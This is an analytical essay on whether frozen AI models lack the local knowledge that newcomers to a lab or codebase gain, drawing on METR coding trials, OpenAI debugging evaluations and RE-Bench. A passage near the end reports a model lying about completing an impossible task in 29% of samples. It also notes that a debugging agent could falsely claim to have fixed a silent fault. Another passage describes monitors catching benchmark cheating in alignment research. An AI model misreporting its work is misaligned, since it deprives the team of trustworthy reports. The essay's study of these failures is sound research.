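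People do not seem to learn a new workplace quickly from documents alone. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of tools for training new developers, reports that newcomers who read source code without help take a long time to adjust. Team leaders interviewed for *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024) complained about how much time and staff it took to pass on knowledge, and sometimes nobody seemed to be responsible for keeping documentation up to date.

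But people read far more slowly than models do, so these figures greatly overstate a frozen model's disadvantage if newcomers spend most of their first months reading. They are a better guide if newcomers spend that time making mistakes that no document would have prevented. None of these studies measured how newcomers divided their time.

### AI researchers who change laboratories

There are no good data on whether AI researchers stay productive after changing laboratories. Patel's guess of about six months for new employees at Safe Superintelligence is an outsider's remark about one company. Counting papers would not settle the question, because leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing after a move may be doing better work than before. The move may also bring a larger computing budget, which could hide the effect of losing local knowledge.

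The laboratories could learn much more by applying the three-part test to their own staff, giving everyone similar research problems and the same computing budget. For coding, METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of a codebase comes closer to such a test.

Until someone measures this for research, it is plausible that skill transfers well between workplaces and plausible that it doesn't. AI laboratories use many of the same programming tools and methods, which should help skill transfer. But they also have private codebases and unpublished results, which a newcomer can't have studied in advance.

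### Why performance falls after a move

Part of a star's decline after changing jobs may come from luck that doesn't repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average analyst scores 100 and a star scores 140, of which 20 points are luck. Without that luck, the star will score about 120 next year, a fall of 14%, even without changing jobs. Comparing movers with equally successful people who stayed removes much of this problem. But some people move at their peak, when they get the best offers, and others leave because their luck has already turned. This selection could account for some of the analysts' decline, though it doesn't easily explain why the decline depended so much on the bank they joined. It is less of a problem for the surgeons, because Huckman and Pisano compared the same surgeons at different hospitals within the same period.

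The other causes need different remedies, and written context would help with only some of them:

| Cause of the fall | Could written context repair it? |
|---|---|
| Missing local facts | Yes, if someone knows that the facts matter and writes them down |
| Missing local skill | Perhaps partly, where people can describe what they do |
| Lost colleagues | Only partly: notes can pass on what they knew, but not do their work |
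| Lost tools or data | No, the person needs access to them or a replacement |
| Less influence over resources | No, someone has to provide the resources |
| Selection or luck | No, because the person has not lost any ability |

A frozen model working inside a laboratory can have the same tools and data as the staff, and can ask them questions. The analysts' most lasting losses followed moves to weaker banks, so they are a poor guide to how the model would perform. The two-year decline after moves between equal banks is more relevant. Those analysts recovered through what they learned working at the new bank, but a frozen model would have to get the equivalent knowledge from its context.

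## Writing code in a large codebase: insiders and outsiders compared

Developers who maintain a codebase know where things are, why odd-looking code is there and what their colleagues will object to. An outsider of equal skill has to find this out, and so does a model with frozen weights at the start of every session. METR has timed insiders and outsiders on the same coding work.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

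Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated AI models by the length of the tasks they could complete, using the time that the same tasks take skilled people. Most of those times came from contractors doing self-contained exercises. To check the ratings against real work, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (reports of a fault or requests for a change) from an internal METR repository of code for analysing AI evaluations. One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks. METR had times from the repository's maintainers for all six, but from contractors for only four:

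| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashed on a missing file path | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 | 1 |
| Correct how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 | 113 | 5.5 | 93 | 0.25 |
| A small job split off from a larger issue | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

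The maintainers scored each solution as they would a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase that they review before accepting. A score of 1 meant they could accept the solution as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant the approach was wrong.

The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long, but these ratios may overstate the value of local knowledge. On each of their four tasks, the contractors needed between 64 and 93 more minutes, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the delay came from reading the code and finding the right place to change it, which only has to be done once per task. If so, the ratio would be much smaller on longer tasks. One task with no contractor time took a maintainer 235 minutes, and an extra 80 minutes would have added only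 about a third. Four tasks can't establish this, though, and longer tasks may also need more local knowledge.

Three of the four tasks took a maintainer only five minutes, so any fixed overhead in the contractor's time greatly increases the ratio. METR staff watched recordings of contractors doing other short tasks and saw that they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The maintainers may also have thought about the problems before they started work. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. The 113-minute solution still needed changes, so its true ratio is higher than 5.5.

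The contractors also lacked some general knowledge. Kwa and colleagues report questions such as "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a publicly available tool for tracking data, and bootstrapping is a standard statistical method, so a maintainer could use knowledge of both at another laboratory. The comparison therefore does not meet the first condition of the three-part test, that insiders and newcomers have equal general skill. Nobody brought the contractors back a month later or gave them a guide to the repository, so the other two conditions remain untested.

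The gap was smaller for reviewing code. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to score a solution, and maintainers took 3.5. But maintainers' scores agreed closely with one another (correlations of 88–91%), while contractors' scores agreed much less (50–60%). The maintainers evidently shared a standard that the contractors had not learned.

Three models from 2024 also attempted the tasks. Their success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. None of them completed the ten-file comment task in about 30 attempts. These frozen models performed like outsiders, though for largely different reasons. They knew the tools and methods that had puzzled the contractors, but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

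### AI help for people who know their code

METR then tested whether AI tools would help insiders. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured the change in time as:

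change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took about 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

This result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still of interest because the developers were thorough insiders. For the later half of the tasks, they rated in advance how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced, and also on tasks where they expected to look up little. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and the trial was too small to test that many reliably.

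The ratings don't show that the AI lacked the insiders' local knowledge, because the developers rated their experience with a type of task, which might include skills they could use in any project. AI can also slow people down on familiar work even if it is equally good at everything, because they do that work faster on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI always does a third of the work and adds 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. On an unfamiliar task that would take a developer 120 minutes alone, AI saves 40 minutes and adds 20, so the developer finishes in 100. On a familiar task that would take the same developer 39 minutes, AI saves 13 and adds 20, so the developer finishes in 46.

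The developers' comments bear more directly on local knowledge. One said that AI often acted like a new contributor to the project and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another said the team knew what data would pass through the code, and so knew that a certain line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developer found this kind of knowledge very hard to give to a model as context. Any one such fact would fit in a comment beside the line. The difficulty is presumably that a mature project has hundreds of them, and a maintainer remembers each one only when somebody is about to make a change that conflicts with it.

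These comments are limited evidence, because the same people misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Some of them also found that AI could fill gaps in their own knowledge. One developer learned from Cursor about a test helper function in their own project that they "didn't even know existed". A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours.

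### The follow-up with newer tools

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
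| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR still thinks the tools were probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures indicate, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. If developers mostly held back tasks of that kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

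The models had not worked on these projects between the two trials, although newer versions of the public code may have entered their training data. If AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, the likely causes are the models' better general ability and tools that search a codebase more thoroughly. That counts against the idea that a lack of local knowledge caused most of the original slowdown.

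The difference between the groups is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature, so they should have had fewer unwritten rules. If unwritten rules were the main obstacle, AI should have helped the new developers more. The estimates suggest it helped them less, but the returning group had only ten people and the two intervals overlap widely.

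### Why maintainers reject AI code

Time saved doesn't show what was wrong with the code that developers had to fix. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers of three well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

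The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told which changes were human and which were AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even insiders disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the rejection rate for AI changes that passed the tests was still roughly 50%.

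The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

| Reason | Typical problem | Plain error or local convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs | Plain error |
| Breaks other code | The change fixes the issue but damages something else | Plain error, though an unwritten dependency may be behind it |
| Code quality | The code is verbose, or ignores the project's standards | Verbosity is mostly a general weakness; the standards are local |

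The faults in the models' code changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests more often than its predecessor's, but maintainers also found more cases where the core function was wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. None of these models had worked on the projects before, so some of what maintainers count as poor quality must depend on the model's training.

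METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the original developer trial. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR staff examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

| Fault | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
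| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Mistakes in core functionality are plain errors. The requirements for tests, documentation and formatting are local conventions, since they vary between projects, but the agent could have looked them up. METR had chosen well-documented projects whose developers discuss everything in public, and had checked that the tasks needed no private information. A newcomer who read the contributors' guide would probably have avoided many of these faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the changes that had passed the tests, for tasks that had originally taken 1.3 hours.

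In both reviews, the agent had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor normally gets several rounds of feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Reviewers' comments are one of the main ways newcomers learn a project's conventions, so an agent that received them might do considerably better without any change to its weights.

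### Rules that nobody wrote down

Other conventions don't appear in any guide. The agent in *PRAXIS* whose tidy implementation failed every test had broken two of these conventions. It had to write a function that sets up a search system for a language model. Such a system converts each passage of text and the user's question into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

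In this project, another part of the program put every question into a fixed template before converting it to numbers. The passages needed the same template, or their numbers could not be properly compared with those of the questions. The agent followed the conversion tool's interface exactly but left out the template. It also passed its language model connection directly to the search engine without adding it to the shared register, so other parts of the program that looked there used a default model instead.

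Neither mistake produced an error message. The program ran, but it searched less accurately and sometimes used the wrong model. This helps to explain why the agent never looked for the missing rules, since agents often investigate only after something visibly fails. Kwa and colleagues had seen the same habit in older models. Even when told where to find the documentation for a programming interface, the agents usually guessed at the commands and read the documentation only after getting an error.

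*PRAXIS* also measured how much ordinary information helps. An agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of tasks in a benchmark of specialised codebases. Giving it all the existing code that each correct solution relied on raised its success rate by a fifth, to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what it learned from exploring the codebase brought a relative gain of only 4.8%.

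They conclude that the agent lacked tacit knowledge. But someone could state either of the two missing rules in a sentence, so the rules are local facts rather than tacit knowledge. The code that handled the questions also contained the template, so an unusually careful outsider might have worked out that the passages needed it too. No human outsiders attempted the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is well behind the best current models, so some of the remaining failures may come from weak general skill.

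The proposed remedy is a kind of practice. It picks important functions in the codebase, deletes their contents and has the agent rewrite them. A program runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any differences, which the agent then tries to fix. If the agent still can't match the original, it is shown the original code. The agent turns these corrections into short notes, each attached to the code it concerns. When an agent later opens that code, the note appears automatically, so the agent sees the rule even if it had no reason to look for one. The success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method.

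The practice exposes silent mistakes by comparing the agent's work with code that already behaves correctly. It is a form of continual learning through notes, with the weights unchanged, and it relies on a program's ability to check code. It works only for conventions that existing code already follows, so it would miss a rule that the team agreed on last week but has not yet applied anywhere.

People who build coding agents describe much the same problem. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. Interviewees said that project conventions, old constraints and the reasons for a design often exist only in developers' heads. One said better search is useless for finding these, because a person can ask the developer why the code is written that way, "but the model has no way to ask". Another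 deliberately kept the agent's context small, because extra material could confuse it.

An agent's inability to ask the staff questions is a different problem from its frozen weights. A company could let its agent message the staff, much as Amodei imagined for his video editor. This would help when the agent detects that it is missing information, but it would not have helped the agent in *PRAXIS*, which had no reason to ask about a template.

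Most of the builders deal with the problem by writing short guides to recurring pitfalls and conventions, which the agent loads when it works on the relevant code. Of those surveyed by Lyu and colleagues, 83.8% rated this as effective, and 73.1% said the same of supplying context in stages, as the agent needs it. These are opinions from people who build such systems, and nobody measured the effect on the code. Tests of memory across sessions address more directly whether notes can replace months of experience.

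One interviewee described a skill that is harder to write down. In this person's view, an exceptional senior developer differs from a strong new graduate largely in taste, including knowing where to make a change. Developers in METR's trial complained that AI put its edits in the wrong place. Some of that taste applies only to one codebase, but the interviewee was describing taste that a senior developer would take to the next job.

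### How far the gap has narrowed

Newer benchmarks try to measure whether maintainers would accept a change, as well as whether it works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Each task comes with the project's written guidelines on testing and style.

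In one example of what the maintainers object to, the task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others directly to the error output. Both methods print the same text today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. An experienced programmer from outside the project could probably have foreseen this, so the mistake looks like a lapse in general skill.

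Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, though changes between the versions may explain part of the rise. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that can disqualify a solution. On that version, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

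Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that nobody states but that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug also exists in a neighbouring part of the program. An agent that misses the second bug has failed to look or to think, because the files contain the information needed to find it, and finding it should not require months at the company.

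The spread of scores also suggests that general skill matters a lot. The eight models Cognition lists had the same files and no history of working on the projects, yet their scores on version 2.0 range from 17.7% to 45.5%. Differences in how much public code each model saw in training might explain a little of this. It is harder to tell why the best models stay below 50%, because Cognition gives no score for skilled human outsiders. The standard is also higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the original, so a maintainer doing ordinary work might also fail some of the tasks.

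Epoch AI studied the pull requests that 41 core contributors made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI told the models to imagine an engineer who already knew the codebase, so the estimates are for an insider. It then added up the estimates for each contributor's working day. The share of these days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

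The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, when there were far more days to count, so the rise in 2026 is probably real. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something simpler, so the rise doesn't mean that AI saved all those hours. Among the three models, the highest estimate for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest.

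The study shows that agents without local knowledge can still contribute a lot of accepted code to a large project when insiders direct them. All 41 contributors have permission to change the code directly, and they can tell an agent about an unwritten rule when a task needs it or catch the agent's mistake in review. It is unknown how much of the output depends on this help. Comparing these insiders with skilled newcomers who use the same agents in their first weeks on the repository would help answer that. Epoch AI collected pull requests from more than 450 other accounts, but its analysis covers only the core group.

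## Debugging: a test built from OpenAI's own delays

Someone debugging research code may start with only a suspicion that a model should have turned out better, whereas a coding task normally starts with a description of the desired change. OpenAI built a test from faults that had delayed its own projects, and its models failed nearly all of it for as long as the company used it. Owen's interviewees, however, expected AI to take over debugging fairly early.

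### Faults that produce no error

An ordinary program with a bug often crashes or displays something obviously wrong, but a training program can have a bug for weeks without doing either. Training keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, and this usually works to some extent even if the program garbles part of the data or miscalculates an average. The result is a silent failure, in which the run finishes and the model works, but slightly less well than it should. Researchers may notice that a score is a point lower than they had hoped, but a bad idea can have the same effect, so a bug may lead them to abandon a good idea.

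In an invented example, a batch of training text is too large for a chip's memory, so the program splits it into two pieces. It calculates the average loss per token for each piece and averages the two results. The first piece contains short documents totaling 100 tokens, with an average loss of 2.0. The second contains long documents totaling 900 tokens, with an average loss of 3.0.

correct average = (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 3.0) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9

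program's average = (2.0 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 2.5

Each token in the short documents now affects the weights nine times as much as each token in the long ones. The loss still falls, and for this batch it looks better than it should. Months later, someone finds that the model is a little weak on long documents.

An engineer could confirm the fault by processing a small batch whole and then in pieces, since the results should match. This check requires no knowledge of the laboratory. Suspecting the averaging is harder, particularly if the team also changed the data and the network design that month.

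### Twenty problems that took a team more than a day

OpenAI says its test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 research and engineering problems from inside the company. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The test got its name because each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The company reported results in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it publishes with new models.

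The model has to identify and explain the root cause of problems including unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle mistakes in code. It works in a container (an isolated computing environment) with access to the code and to records of the runs, such as logs and experiment data. The score is the share of single attempts that succeed, so one success in ten tries does not count as solving the problem.

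The system cards describe the problems only by type and give no sample or marking scheme. For the averaging fault, a test-taker in this format might be given the code, logs and scores from an old run and a new one, and asked why the new model is worse at long documents. A correct answer would presumably have to name the averaging, since "long documents are harder" would be true but would not explain the change.

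In that version, the model has all the information it needs to explain the drop. But suppose the team had also made its long-document test harder that week and mentioned this only in conversation. Part of the drop would then come from the harder test, and the model could not fully explain it however well it reasoned. Whether a problem requires only general skill or also a local fact can depend on what the team happened to write down.

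### Scores from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that gpt-5-thinking had the highest score, at 2%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then made what OpenAI called "meaningful gains", and GPT-5.2-Codex reached 8.33%, which OpenAI still listed as the best result in March 2026. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower, and in April it gave that model's score as 5.8%. That was the highest of the three models compared, so the newly released GPT-5.5 did no better.

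Each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points. A score of 2% is less than half a problem, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. The best score, 8.33%, could be five successes in 60 attempts, which is fewer than two problems solved per run on average. The difference between 8.33% and 5.8% is about half a problem, so the apparent decline in 2026 may well be chance.

OpenAI's models did much better on another internal test, Monorepo-Bench. Each prompt, written by a person, describes a change like those OpenAI employees make to a large internal repository, and hidden tests check the model's code. By July 2026 the models scored close to the top of the scale. They had no memory of working at OpenAI in either test, but they could still write code for its repository. The main difference is probably that the Monorepo-Bench prompt states what needs to change, whereas in diagnosis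 the model has to find that out.

### Why OpenAI dropped the test

OpenAI dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a review had found that some problems "were not solvable under test conditions", which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say how many. Their effect on the scores is easy to estimate:

corrected score = reported score ÷ share of problems that were solvable

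If five of the 20 problems were impossible, the best score, counting only the solvable ones, would rise from 8.33% to about 11%. If ten were impossible, it would rise to about 17%. The models would still have failed most of the solvable problems unless nearly all 20 were impossible.

Knowing why the problems were impossible would be more useful, but OpenAI's short explanation fits three possible reasons. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, so nobody could reproduce them in a container. In other cases, someone may have deleted a log. Or the solution may have depended on something only the team knew, which would be a clear case of missing local knowledge.

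### The replacement: 41 research bugs

OpenAI now relies on the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which it had run alongside the old test in April. The evaluation contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on this in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs.

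GPT-5.5 therefore solved about half of the newer set of OpenAI's problems and almost none of the older set. For both sets, it had the company's records but no memory of the events, so missing local knowledge can explain the gap only if the older problems depended on that knowledge much more. The older problems were probably harder in general, and some were impossible. OpenAI may also have graded the two sets differently.

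The way OpenAI chose the older problems also makes local facts a less likely explanation. In the earlier invented example, an insider solved the problem in twenty minutes by remembering last spring's fault. Such a fault would not have entered the test, because it would not have held up a team for a day. The 20 problems therefore exclude most faults that someone could fix quickly by remembering the laboratory's past problems. Local skill may still have helped the team solve the 20 problems eventually.

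The rise from 50.5% to 78.05% is better evidence about what the models lacked, because the bugs were the same and GPT-6 Astra had no more experience of working at OpenAI than GPT-5.5 did. To OpenAI, the improvement suggests that the model is better at searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes, skills that would be useful at any laboratory. Some of the gain could come from local knowledge if OpenAI had begun to train its models on its internal records. If it had not, weak general skill must have caused many of the earlier failures.

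GPT-6 Astra's score is still below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. It is unclear what such an engineer would score with the same files. OpenAI's researchers solved all 41 bugs, but the test could include only bugs that someone had solved, since it needed known answers. A different engineer, without help from colleagues, might do worse than the model.

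The remaining failures are hard to classify. OpenAI found in April that models were less reliable on the bugs that would have taken people longest, though it called its estimates of those times very rough. In this analysis, it counted any help that would let a stuck researcher continue as a success, including a partial explanation. Longer problems may require more local knowledge, but they also have more steps at which a model can make a mistake.

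Models can be useful for debugging even if they fail the hardest problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* reports OpenAI's claim that its team used early versions of the model to find bugs during training. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.8% on the older test. But most bugs don't hold up a team for a day, and people presumably chose where the model looked.

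### Noticing that something is wrong

In one way, a debugging problem in a test is easier than monitoring a live run, because somebody has already noticed the fault and collected the records. During a live run, an engineer first has to decide whether there is a fault.

Six tasks in the newer test come closer to this. In real experiments, OpenAI had found misbehaving models and badly made training environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error). The model being tested has to rediscover these problems without knowing what to look for. But someone still chose cases that contain a problem, so these tasks don't measure how often a model would raise false alarms on healthy runs.

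Models already do well at finding faults that cause obvious failures. In a security test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol spent days looking for weaknesses in widely used software, including web browsers. It reproduced crashes and analysed their causes. Its main limitation was judging which leads deserved deep investigation. Someone debugging a training run must make similar choices, usually without a crash to show that a lead is real.

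Monitoring may depend more on local knowledge than the rest of debugging does. Loss curves are never smooth, and an engineer who has watched many runs at one laboratory learns which wobbles are normal there. A model might learn much of this from the logs of past runs, if the laboratory keeps them and notes how each run turned out. It could then compare a new curve with hundreds of old ones, which is more than most engineers have seen. But if the laboratory keeps only the logs of successful runs, the model will have no examples of the signs of a failing run.

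The team must also be able to trust what the model reports. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. OpenAI reported that the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A debugging agent that did this could report that it had fixed a silent failure, and the team might have no crash or failed test to show otherwise. Better documents about the laboratory would probably not have made GPT-5.5 more honest. The problem may be shrinking, though. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

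### What newly hired engineers could show

When a model solves one of these problems, the records and its general knowledge must have been enough to solve it. A failure is harder to explain without the comparison with skilled outsiders described earlier. Engineers in their first week at the company would suit that comparison because they have almost no memory of its work.

Suppose OpenAI gave three groups the same bugs, files and tools. They would have a day for each bug and could not ask colleagues questions. The first group would be engineers who had just arrived from other laboratories. The second would be equally skilled engineers who had worked at OpenAI for at least a year but had not been involved with these bugs. The third would be copies of the model.

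| New engineers | Established engineers | Model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly succeed | Mostly succeed | Mostly fails | The model is weak at diagnosis |
| Mostly fail | Mostly succeed | Mostly fails | The new engineers and the model lack local knowledge |
| Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Mostly fails | The files are incomplete, or the bugs are too hard for one day |
| Mostly fail | Mostly succeed | Mostly succeeds | The knowledge was in the files, but the new engineers did not find it in time |

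If the established engineers were the only ones to succeed, OpenAI could finish the three-part test by giving some of the new engineers old incident reports and retesting the others months later, on bugs they had not seen.

The comparison would have to avoid bugs that the established engineers already knew about. Colleagues talk about faults that delay major projects, so the best choices would be bugs from before these engineers joined. The comparison would also need many attempts, because if new engineers solved eight of 20 bugs and established engineers solved 12, the difference could easily be chance. Twenty engineers attempting all 41 bugs would take 820 working days, but only 80 if each attempted four. A company whose bugs can hold up an entire team could spare 80 days, though the test would still detect only a large difference.

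A cheaper experiment would test only the model. OpenAI could run it on each bug twice, once with the usual files and once with incident reports and staff messages from before the team found the cause. A much higher score the second time would show that the model had lacked local facts. If the score stayed the same, the model might be weak at diagnosis, or it might need knowledge that nobody had written down. OpenAI would need the comparison with people to tell which.

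## Improving a measurable score: agents and human experts compared

Some research tasks produce a score after every attempt. A researcher trying to make a program run faster, or a small model give fewer false answers, can learn within minutes or hours whether a change helped. Someone debugging a training run, by contrast, may not know how close they are to the cause until they find it. The goal and rules of a scored task usually fit on a page, so neither a newcomer to the lab nor a frozen model should be at much of a disadvantage. When a model does badly at such a task, the most likely reason is weak general research skill.

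### RE-Bench and the slope of the human curve

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts on seven tasks of this kind. One task is to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new examples). In total, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution.

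The best agents of 2024 did well when time was short and lost their lead when it was long:

| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agents |

The agents' scores did not fall between two hours and eight, so the experts' scores must have at least quadrupled. METR mostly used an agent's extra hours for fresh runs, some as short as 30 minutes, and kept the best result. The agent starts each run with no knowledge of the earlier ones, and a run helps only if it beats them all, so each extra run adds less than the one before. An expert in the sixth hour knows what failed in the first five. The experts' faster improvement therefore suggests that they were learning during the task.

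Some of the rise in the experts' scores has causes other than learning. The experts needed time to read the code and set up their work, which lowered their two-hour scores. The 32-hour score is the best of several eight-hour attempts, so the rise after eight hours doesn't show whether experts learn more over longer periods. Anything they did learn came from one day of work on one problem. A model can hold that kind of knowledge in its context or in notes, so the result is poor evidence that this kind of research takes months of experience in one place.

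### Newer models on the same tasks

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates from METR's run logs, with each run marked as a pass or a fail. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, passed 9% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on a scale that compares scores with human results, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94.

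Anthropic has its own set of scored research tasks, and most of them are now too easy for its models as well. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up a program for training a language model about 52-fold on average. Anthropic treats a speedup of more than 4-fold as equal to four to eight hours of expert work. Three of the tasks have a threshold score representing 40 hours of expert work, and the model passed that threshold on two of them.

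As with OpenAI's debugging problems, higher scores on unchanged tasks suggest better general skill, though some solutions may be in the training data.

### Agents that look for ways to fix a model's behaviour

Many of the RE-Bench tasks are largely engineering. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems that also call for a research idea. They picked ten alignment failures, which are kinds of behaviour that developers don't want, such as deception, giving in to a user's false belief (sycophancy) and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each one they took a small open model that showed the failure and had agents search for a training method that would reduce it. The search went as follows:

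1. Four agents survey the published research and write up each method in enough detail to repeat it.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey. Each proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Monitoring models read the code and reject it if it uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or differs from the description.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
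5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agents see the result on a shared forum and leaderboard.

The agents repeated the last four steps for up to 48 hours. Each round was a fresh session with the same frozen weights. Information about an agent's earlier attempts came from a file of notes, which provided the continuity that the short runs on RE-Bench lacked.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

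share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

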